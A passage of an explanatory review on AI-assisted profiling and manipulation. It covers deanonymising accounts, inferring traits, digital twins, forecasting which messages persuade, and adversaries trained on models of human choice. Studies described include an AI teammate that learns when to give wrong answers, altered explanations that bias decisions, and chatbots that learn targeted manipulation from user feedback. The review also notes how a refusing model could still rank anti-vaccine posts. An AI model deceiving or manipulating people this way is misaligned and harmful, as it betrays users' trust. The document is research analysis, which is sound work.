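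In one test, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. They set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the reported matches were correct. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1% of the true matches. The search step alone found 4.4%, and adding the model that reads the shortlist raised this to 45.1%.

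They also gave an agent with web access the edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users and asked it to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the others, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These people were easier to find than most, because the researchers had chosen users who openly linked to their LinkedIn pages and then removed the links. Someone who is trying to stay anonymous probably reveals less.

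Accounts are much easier to link when they contain more text. Lermen and colleagues split the activity of Reddit users who discussed films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### How profiles go wrong

A search that starts from a name can return several people who share it. If a program picks the wrong one, the facts it collects will fit together perfectly well because they all describe a real person, just not the intended one. The risk depends on how often the right person is there to be found. Lermen and colleagues' formula for the share of reported matches that are correct can be written as

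precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of targets who are in the database at all, t is the share of those whom the system matches correctly, w is the share whom it matches to someone else, and f is the share of absent targets for whom it names somebody anyway. Suppose that t is 50%, w is 2% and f is 1%. If every target is in the database, 96% of the matches are correct. If only one target in a hundred is, the figure falls to 33%, although the system itself is no worse. A stricter threshold can restore precision at the price of missing more people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

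Other facts are about the right person but out of date. Jobs and relationships change, unlike a birthplace. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that this is why likes predicted relationship status less well than they predicted gender. Deleting an old post may not help. Chen and colleagues found that AI search tools often kept showing information from deleted posts, including phone numbers.

Language models tend to fall back on stereotypes when the evidence is weak. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama mistook 165 of the 360 women for men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed only 53% of the Pakistani users in Pakistan. When it named a country outside the study, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. Its explanations often treated technical skill as a sign of being male or Western, and fluent English as a sign of living in America. A model's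 explanation does not always give the real cause of its answer, but the errors fit these stereotypes.

Asking the model again would not necessarily expose such mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a model's personality scores were very similar across three runs but only weakly related to the participants' own answers.

A person's public traces sometimes don't contain the information an attacker wants. Many tests use material with plenty of personal clues, but *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that real online activity is noisy and may have little to do with personal attributes. An attacker does not know in advance which kind of material they have.

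### Knowing someone's traits and knowing what would move them

Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurance adverts could emphasise security to anxious people and potential threats to calm ones. This sounds plausible, but they did not test it. Their model predicts who is anxious, but the advertiser needs to know how much each advert changes what anxious people buy, which is the effect τ(x). As with the reminders to the New York students, the people a model can identify may not be the ones whose behaviour a message changes.

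Even if a trait affects how people respond, much of the advantage of targeting it disappears when it has to be estimated. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with falling for a certain scam, and a model's estimate of the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the trait itself. If the estimate contains no other relevant information, its correlation with falling for the scam is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Suppose also that 10% of people would fall for the scam and that scores are normally distributed. Contacting only the tenth of people with the highest estimates would raise the success rate to about 12%, compared with about 17% if the trait were known exactly. The 0.2 is invented, but 0.3 is typical of the research on likes and similar traces. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis with correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for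 the five traits.

Plain facts about a person can be useful to a manipulator without any theory of personality. Someone who knows where a person works and who their manager is can pose as that manager, whether the target is anxious or calm. A recent job loss may also be a better guide to what would sway someone this week than a trait that hardly changes over a lifetime.

None of this evidence shows whether models can identify people who are unusually vulnerable to fraud or pressure. Staab and colleagues scored their models against human labels, and Zaman and Garimella used survey answers. Neither study recorded who had lost money to a scam or given in to pressure. In Zaman and Garimella's data, 12% of the personal messages concerned mood or personality and 6% concerned money, which might help predict vulnerability. To test this, researchers would have to use a model to rank people by vulnerability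 first and then send everyone a harmless test scam, including those ranked least vulnerable. Otherwise they could not tell whether the people ranked most vulnerable were easier to deceive than the rest.

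## How well AI predicts a particular person

Another way to test a profile is to give it to a language model, ask the model to answer questions as the person it describes would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Researchers call a model used this way a digital twin, and firms already sell them for market research. If a twin were accurate enough, an attacker could use it to rehearse an approach before trying it on the real person.

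Published estimates of that accuracy range from very good to barely useful. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the answers.

### High scores without individual knowledge

Suppose a survey asks people to rate something from 0 to 100, and five of them answer 60, 70, 70, 70 and 80. A program that predicts 70 for everybody is wrong by four points on average. Its accuracy is 96 out of 100, although it has no information about any of the five.

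Correlations can mislead in the same way. Suppose most people answer about 20 to a second question. A program that always predicts 70 for the first question and 20 for the second will correlate with almost anyone's answers, because the typical answers to the two questions differ. To test whether a program can tell people apart, researchers have to calculate the correlation across people for one question at a time.

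*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on using language models as stand-ins for human respondents. Of the 52 that used the models' predictions, only six compared them with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six checked whether the model did better than predicting the average answer for everyone.

Ahn and colleagues compared a language model's predictions with the average answer on four public datasets. The average answer beat the model on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One of the datasets was Twin-2K-500, a survey in which about 2,000 US adults answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice. The model was 89.0% as accurate at predicting people's answers as those people were at repeating them, while the average answer reached 92.6%.

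The comparison favours the average, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question, which the model did not have. A model could also predict less accurately than the average and still detect something about individuals. Measuring how much it detects requires removing the average first.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues split each answer in three steps:

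answer = average answer + personal deviation

personal deviation = stable part + noise

stable part = general tendency + question-specific part

For example, suppose people rate their trust in their bank at 60 on average, and Anna rates hers at 80. Her deviation is 20 points. If she could answer many times without remembering her earlier answers, she might average 74, so 14 of the 20 points are stable and 6 are noise. She might also give ratings 2 points higher than other people's on most questions. That leaves 12 points that are specific to her and this question:

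80 = 60 + 2 + 12 + 6.

Nobody can see these parts in a single answer. But if the same people answer the same questions twice, and the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between their two deviations equals the stable share of the variation:

correlation = Var(stable) / (Var(stable) + Var(noise)).

For 49 questions in Twin-2K-500 that people answered again after about four weeks, 61.2% of the variation in personal deviations was stable. The rest was noise, which no model can predict, so 61.2% is the most that any predictor could explain.

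The digital twins in this dataset explained 5.28%, or about 9% of that ceiling. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and based their predictions on each person's answers to other questions.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variation | How much the twin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | About a third |
| Question-specific part | 54.8% | About a tenth |
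| Noise | 38.8% | None |

Most of what makes people's answers individual is in the middle row, where the twins did worst. A profile that describes someone as generally trusting may help a little with every question about trust, but it doesn't reveal that this person distrusts banks.

### What an earlier answer adds

Ahn and colleagues also tried predicting each person's second answer to a question directly from their first, without a model. The first answer, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the question-specific part, compared with about 10% for the model. An earlier answer explains 0.612², or about 37%, of all the variation in deviations, including the noise. That is seven times as much as the twin explains.

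What a person did the last time they faced the same choice is a better predictor than a long general description of them. But for most of the choices an attacker cares about, no such record exists. Few people have already received a particular fraudulent request and left a trace of how they responded. The closest substitute might be a record of similar scams the person has fallen for, but Ahn and colleagues had no data of that kind.

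Related information can partly replace an earlier answer. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part. On 29 other questions they recovered less than 1%, although people's answers to these were nearly as stable. The profiles included party and political ideology, which probably explains the difference. An attacker with a general profile might therefore guess someone's view on a tax reasonably well, but not how they would respond to an unfamiliar offer.

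### Digital twins in 19 new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of digital twins, put new questions to 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants. Its 19 studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article on social media or attitudes towards hiring by algorithm. Each participant's twin, built on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

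| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers already score 0.629, so the accuracy column starts high. Going from 14 facts to more than 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The correlation rose more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.197, but Peng and colleagues compare the final figure to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The 0.080 in the second row does not come from knowledge of individuals. Some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.)

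The two measures can diverge because a twin may rank people correctly but get their scores wrong. In an example from the paper, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that uses only demographics predicts 3 for both. A model with the full profile predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the model with the full profile correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

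An attacker choosing whom to contact only needs to rank people correctly. In the invented scam from the previous section, a correlation of 0.2 raised the success rate from 10% to about 17%. But the correlation of 0.197 is an average over attitudes, intentions and test answers, and may not carry over to scams.

Some of the errors that Peng and colleagues found would be a particular problem for anyone rehearsing a deception on the twins. The twins' answers were too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly where the real people made mistakes. They did not reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding an option changes which of the original options people prefer. They also failed to show people's tendency to stick with a preselected option in a new experiment, though they showed it strongly in a classic one that was probably described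 in the model's training data. A manipulative message often relies on lapses in reasoning, so a twin without those lapses could make an effective lure look ineffective. Other errors could make a lure look more effective than it is. For instance, the twins were more inclined than their human counterparts to agree that people are fair and can be trusted.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model with no profile than to those of the person each twin was meant to imitate. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

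### What improves the predictions

Ahn and colleagues reanalysed these predictions with the average answers removed, using the 133 questions that had suitable scales. The table shows how much of the variation in personal deviations each method explained.

| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with no profile | 0.10% |
| GPT-4.1 with demographic facts | 2.19% |
| GPT-4.1 with the full profile | 4.44% |
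| GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models | 2.19% to 3.44% |
| Regression trained on other participants | 9.00% |

The 4.44% is small but real, since it fell to less than 0.04% when Ahn and colleagues randomly swapped the predictions among participants. Richer profiles improved the predictions, but the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both did worse than GPT-4.1.

A ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, did best. It used the same records as the profiles and explained 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the language model. It had the great advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, so Ahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of how much information the records contain, not as a fair competitor.

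An attacker might well have the same advantage, though. A scammer who sends the same message to thousands of people learns who responded, as does a platform that shows them the same advert. Either can fit a regression to those responses and use it to predict how the next thousand people will respond. The evidence here suggests this would predict individuals better than asking a language model to imagine each one. An AI system could also practise against a model trained on such responses.

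Fine-tuning on human answers made GPT-4.1's twins more realistic as a group, but more of their answers matched the wrong people. The spread of the model's predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini recovered less than a tenth as much.

A model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments shows a similar weakness. It explained 7.57% of the variation in personal deviations in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 others, less than the 1.77% that GPT-4o-mini explained in the same 40 without this training.

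### Twins built from long interviews

The best evidence that twins can work is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated these two weeks later.

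The first version of the study reported that twins built from the interviews were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. On its own, this figure has the problem that Ahn and colleagues describe. Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and added the missing baseline.

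| Information used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None, always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins' accuracy was two thirds of the way from that of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. That is much better than the result in the 19 studies, and the twins could not have achieved it by predicting the most common answer for everyone.

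Several differences between the studies might explain why their results differ. The General Social Survey asks about religion, work, family and politics, which people discuss at length when they tell their life story. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had already removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The twins with survey answers also had the person's replies to related questions. By contrast, Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new situations.

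The newer model may also have helped, but better data seems to matter more. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, got 69.0% of answers right with the interview and survey data, and 75.2% after fine-tuning on other participants, which beats Claude Opus 5.5. With the same fine-tuning but only demographic facts, it got 62.2%. A conventional statistical model that used survey answers and no interviews got 72.6%. Both the fine-tuned and statistical models had learned from other people's answers to the same questions, like the regression in Ahn and colleagues' analysis.

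The rows near the top of the table may be the most relevant to an attacker. Demographic facts were almost useless for predicting a person's answers, and so was a paragraph the person wrote about their own background and personality. Many profiles that an attacker could put together from public traces contain little more than that. But an attacker would not need a full two-hour interview. After Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the interview-based twins still got 67.1% right. Over a few weeks, people can easily tell a chatbot as much as those shortened transcripts contained.

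The personality results show how correlations can mislead. The predictions of twins given only demographic facts correlated at 0.73 with people's scores on the Big Five traits. Yet their average error, 0.65 on a five-point scale, was the same as the error from predicting the average score for everyone. The correlation was high because it was calculated across the five traits within each person, and some traits have higher averages than others. Adding the interviews and surveys reduced the error to 0.47, about halfway to the 0.30 difference between people's own scores on the two occasions.

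Three members of Park's team have founded Simile, which sells simulations of this kind. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Centaur

A model can learn from the choices of many people instead of a detailed description of one person. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. Many of the experiments were games, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers wrote out each experiment in ordinary language and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices.

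They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose data they had held back from training, and scored it by the probability it gave to each choice a person actually made. The geometric mean of these probabilities, which penalises confident mistakes, was about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared.

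The model also did well on experiments that differed from those in its training. It was trained on a game with a story about spaceships, and still predicted people's choices when the story was about magic carpets. It also predicted choices in a slot-machine game with three options, having only seen games with two or more than three. It even predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, though Binz and colleagues had not included any such problems in the training data.

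Centaur predicts each choice from the choices that the same person has already made in the same experiment. It often has dozens of recent examples of that person facing nearly the same decision, which is the kind of information that worked best in Ahn and colleagues' study. Its success is consistent with past behaviour being useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that a model can predict what someone will do without data on their earlier choices.

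*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that reproducing people's behaviour is a sign that a model thinks as they do, and argues that anyone evaluating a fine-tuned model needs to examine its training data carefully. The first point matters a lot for psychology but not much for an attacker, who only needs accurate predictions. The second matters for both, since a model may do well only on decisions that resemble its training examples.

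The other criticism comes from an experiment in which Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the base for their digital twins and got worse results than with GPT. They suggest the cause might be the older Llama model Centaur is built on, the format of the profiles or the unfamiliar questions, but they did not investigate which. Whatever the cause, training on 10 million choices in laboratory games did not carry over to predicting how particular people would answer questions about news, work and shopping.

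### Forecasting the average effect of a message

Someone who sends everyone the same message only needs to know which message works best on average, and language models are much better at predicting that than at predicting how a particular person will respond.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) draws on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, which measured 469 effects on a total of 119,330 people. For each experiment, GPT-4 simulated how Americans with various demographic profiles would respond after reading each version of the material. The forecast effect was the difference between the average simulated responses to two versions.

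An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's forecasts and the real effects. The forecasts were about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. They were also accurate for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not simply have memorised the results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5.

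The forecasts get the order of effects right more often than their size. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study, GPT-4's estimates were around twice as large as the real effects. In five experiments by Park and colleagues, twins given the interviews and surveys overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and twins given only demographic facts overestimated them by 8.2. This is partly because Park and colleagues measured effects relative to how much people's answers vary, and simulated people's answers vary too little.

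Exaggeration in the forecasts matters little for choosing among messages, because doubling every forecast would not change which message ranks highest. Suppose an attacker has ten messages whose effects follow a bell curve, with an average of 3 percentage points and a standard deviation of 1 point. A message chosen at random would change the outcome by 3 points on average, and the best of the ten by about 4.5. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, the message with the highest forecast would change the outcome by about 4.3 points on average.

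But 0.85 is probably too high for this purpose. It covers experiments on many topics, some of which produce larger effects than others. An attacker usually compares messages that all have the same aim, which is closer to a megastudy, where researchers test many interventions against one outcome. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though expert forecasters did no better. If the correlation were 0.4, the chosen message in the example would have an effect of about 3.6 points. That is still better than choosing at random, and it takes little effort because the attacker does not have to contact anyone.

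Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley describes the result, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

These forecasts concern the effect of one message on a whole population or, at their most specific, on a large group. They don't show which message would work best on Anna. To find out whether tailoring messages to individuals helps, researchers have to run experiments, as they have done with personalised arguments.

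### From survey answers to actions

Most of this research predicts how people answer surveys, but a fraudster needs to predict whether they will click on a link or send money. The closest these studies come to such behaviour is a set of economic games in which Park and colleagues let participants win up to $10. Players decided, for example, how much money to share with or entrust to a stranger.

Here the twins did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were wrong by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for the average choice. When people chose again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Two hours of interview and a long survey did not help, even though the same material worked well for predicting attitudes. The twins' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money,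 and fine-tuning made the model contribute too much instead.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, this gap matters for fraud, because victims are often under pressure and would have given a sensible answer in a survey. But the evidence comes from five artificial games with small sums, which are only a rough guide to how someone would respond to an urgent request from their bank.

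The age of the models tested is another reason for caution. Neither Ahn and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested anything newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and most of the forecasting results come from GPT-4. Claude Opus 5.5 is more recent, but none of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those models might make better use of a profile, though they could not recover information it does not contain.

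Records of a person's actions may help more than their self-descriptions. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model accurately predicted a person's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, collected with their consent. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy. Such a record often includes many past examples of the choice being predicted. The companies that run people's devices and accounts can collect it much more easily than a stranger can, unless the stranger has already broken into them.

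## Training an AI against a model of human choice

An attacker with a model that predicts people's choices can use it to train a second program. The program tries thousands of approaches on the model and keeps those that work, and only then does the attacker use them on people. This avoids having to experiment on people directly, but it depends on the model responding to unfamiliar inputs as people would. The clearest demonstration is *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020).

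### A game with 25 rewards on each side

Their main experiment uses a game that Dan and Loewenstein designed for a competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A player chooses between two options 100 times. On each trial, a schedule determines whether each option carries a reward. The player learns whether the chosen option carried a reward, but not whether the other one did. The schedule must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, and its designer tries to get players to choose one option, the target, as often as possible.

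The rule limits the rewards the schedule assigns, not the ones the player receives. If a player chooses the target on a trial when the other option carries a reward, the player never sees that reward, but it still counts toward the limit. A designer who knew every choice in advance could give the player 25 wins on the target and none on the other option, while still assigning 25 to each.

There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, so nobody can try them all. Dan and Loewenstein searched for good ones by simulating a player who follows Q-learning, a standard model of learning from rewards. The player keeps an estimate Q of each option's value and updates it after choosing that option:

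Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α sets the speed of learning. The player then favours the option with the higher estimate.

A common-sense schedule, with all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end, made this simulated player choose the target 55% of the time. The best fixed schedule the researchers found reached 64%, and one that adapted to the player's choices reached 70%. Schedules optimised for a different model of learning did worse than the common-sense one. With those, the same player chose the target 53% of the time when the schedule was fixed and 52% when it was adaptive.

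### Imitating people, then practising on the imitation

Dezfouli and colleagues did not choose a theory of learning in advance. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a network to imitate people. The training data came from 484 people who had played Dan and Loewenstein's game with ordinary schedules. The network was recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from one trial to the next. After each trial it takes in the player's choice and the result, updates its memory and outputs a probability for each option. Training raised the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made, as Centaur's training later did on a much larger scale. The network was tiny, with Dezfouli and colleagues settling on ten memory units.

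2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the imitation. Before each trial, the adversary receives the imitation's memory and the number of rewards already assigned, and decides whether to reward both options, neither or just one. It scores a point whenever the imitation chooses the target. By trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it learns to maximise its expected total over the whole game. It therefore has to plan ahead, since a reward that it uses now is not available later.

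3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people, whom they recruited online and paid $0.40 plus a cent for each reward. The imitation no longer made any choices. It followed each person's moves and passed its updated memory to the adversary.

These people chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from players with no preference. The model learned from a pooled group and had no facts about the person playing, so it represented people in general. But the attack still adapted to each player's moves during the game.

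The 50% benchmark is rather low. Dezfouli and colleagues did not report how often people would choose the target under a common-sense schedule, which might have produced some of the 20-point gain without any model.

### How the adversary steered people

In simulated games, the trained adversary starts by repeatedly assigning rewards to the target option. Once the player has settled on the target, the adversary assigns the other option's rewards to trials on which the player is unlikely to choose that option, which Dezfouli and colleagues call "burning" them. Meanwhile it rewards the target only occasionally, which saves rewards for later and hardly weakens the player's preference. If the player tries the other option, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often.

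The adversary also adapts to players who tend to alternate. Such a player might try the other option, get nothing and return to the target on the next trial. The adversary puts one of the other option's rewards on that return trial, when the player will probably miss it.

The adversary never misreports a result, but the player forms a false impression of the options because the rewards they see are a biased sample of the rewards assigned.

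Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against an imitation of a Q-learning player, then ran each of the two adversaries against the imitation the other had trained on. The table shows how often each imitation chose the target.

| | Imitation of Q-learning | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Adversary trained on people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

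Most of the advantage disappears when the adversary has trained against a player that learns differently from its target. People evidently don't learn quite as Q-learning assumes. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found further support for this in a large dataset of people learning from rewards. Successful models needed flexible memories of past events, which calls into question all models that only adjust a running estimate up or down.

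The adversary did better against the model of human choice (76.4%) than against people (70%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test. Another likely cause is that the adversary learned to exploit the model's errors as well as real human habits. The model was trained on ordinary games, and an adversary can create situations that rarely occur in them. The model's predictions are less reliable in those situations, and a tactic that relies on a wrong prediction will fail on a person. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem.

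### Causing mistakes and winning trust

The same method worked in two other tasks. One tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. Participants see 350 shapes and have to press the space bar for the common kind, which makes up 90% of them, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It trained against a model that imitated 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order.

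The 139 new participants made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the 9.5 for a random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but it still spread them out. A cluster would probably have kept people alert. The adversary received no information about how the current participant was responding, so it relied only on a model of people in general. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result may not hold for the least attentive people.

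The other task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units and sends any amount x to a trustee. The experimenters triple it, and the trustee returns a share s of the tripled amount. The round's earnings are:

investor: 20 − x + 3xs

trustee: 3x(1 − s).

If the investor sends 10 units and the trustee returns a third of the resulting 30, both end the round with 20.

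Dezfouli and colleagues trained a model to imitate 232 people who had received random repayments on their investments. By training against this model, the adversary, which played the trustee, learned that people invest more after a generous repayment. The researchers trained two versions of the adversary with different goals.

One version of the AI trustee maximised its own earnings and was tested on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, sometimes returning up to 75% to someone who had invested little. Then it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

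The other version, tested on 155 people, was designed to equalize the two players' total earnings. It also began with generous repayments to encourage larger investments, because an investor who sends fewer than 5 units earns more than the trustee in that round even if the trustee keeps everything. Later it repaid in proportion to what people invested, and the final gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments or the selfish version. Both versions used a model of people in general, but the adversary adjusted to the current player's investments.

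### Changing the explanation instead of the reward

Someone who wants to influence a decision usually can't control the rewards of each option, but may be able to change the information people see. Li and Yin tested this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Participants judged, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI gave them a recommendation and explained it with scores showing how much each fact counted for or against it.

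Li and Yin first trained a small network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They had data from only 42 to 80 people for each of four tasks, and the network predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. They then held the case and the recommendation fixed and searched for the explanation e that made a chosen decision most likely:

maximise P(chosen decision | case, recommendation, e),

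on condition that the scores in e still added up to support the AI's recommendation. Within that limit, an explanation can make a recommendation look well founded or barely justified.

In one test, the goal was to make people's decisions less fair, for instance by leading them to rate men as high earners and women as low earners. In three of the four tasks, participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions, on at least one of two measures, than those who saw ordinary ones. The evidence was weaker in the fourth task, spotting toxic text. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong, though similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

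The same technique could also help people. When Li and Yin altered explanations so that people would accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. The exception was again the toxic text task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

The model was of people in general and received no information about the individual participant, so everyone in a group saw the same altered explanation for a given case. Li and Yin compared these explanations only with ordinary ones, so it's unclear how much better the network was than a person who distorted the scores by hand.

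### An AI teammate that chooses when to be wrong

An attacker who repeatedly gives bad advice risks losing the target's trust. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 25 teams of three students, who answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered separately, saw the AI's answer, discussed it and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it gave to whoever was right.

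For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score by choosing when to give a wrong answer. When it gave one, it backed the student with the best record so far, if that student was also wrong.

To plan these errors, the AI needed a model of how trust changes. One version used a simple formula from psychology, in which average trust after n successes and m failures is

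(1 + an) / (2 + an + bm),

where a and b set how strongly people react to each. If both are 1, an AI with seven right answers and three wrong ones has a trust level of 8/12, or 67%. One more wrong answer lowers it to 8/13, or 62%. The attacker has to weigh that loss against the damage the wrong answer does now. The other version used a neural network that predicted how teams would divide their points, based mainly on how often each member had been right in the last five rounds.

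The neural network modeled people in general, while the researchers fitted the formula after the tenth round, once they had seen how people reacted to the AI. The neural network did more harm. Scores fell significantly in the 13 teams that faced it (p < 0.01), but the fall in the 12 teams that faced the formula could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The formula was also much cruder, so this result doesn't show that individual information is useless.

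Both comparisons use the same teams' first ten rounds as the baseline. An AI that gave more wrong answers at random might also have lowered their scores, and Musaffar and colleagues do not report testing this. The difference between the two attacks is better evidence that the quality of the model matters.

The students came to distrust the AI, but only after it had made them lose points. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe attacks of this kind as self-limiting, because people who stop relying on an AI are no longer affected by its errors. In their simulations, attacking more often was not always more effective, and the timing of the attacks mattered. Musaffar and colleagues think their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world. It requires immediate feedback on who was right, which is normal in a trivia game but rare elsewhere.

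### Misleading explanations without a model of people

An attacker may not need to model people. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated how much they trusted an AI's answers to 40 questions. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. A language model had written an explanation for each answer in a preset style, such as a neutral tone with citations. The study used no learned model of people in general or of any participant.

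In about 65% of cases, participants said the explanation was the main reason for their rating. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, not a statistically significant difference. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers much less than correct ones, but on difficult questions they trusted the wrong ones slightly more.

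These results suggest that a fluent explanation makes it hard to recognise a wrong answer on an unfamiliar subject. They don't show how much the choice of style added, because the main comparison is between wrong and correct answers written in the same styles. Participants also rated their trust without having to act on it.

Some groups were better than others at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers 0.14 points below correct ones, while those aged 65 and over, a small group, rated them 1.07 points below. An attacker might use such differences to choose targets, although the differences could reflect what each group knew about the questions.

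### Learning to single out susceptible users

In all of these experiments, researchers set out to build an attack. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training a chatbot on its users' approval could be enough to produce manipulation, without anyone intending it. Other language models simulated all of the users.

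In each round of training, the chatbot talks to many users, each of whom gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. An algorithm then makes replies like the popular ones more likely and those like the unpopular ones less likely. Williams and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that had already undergone safety training.

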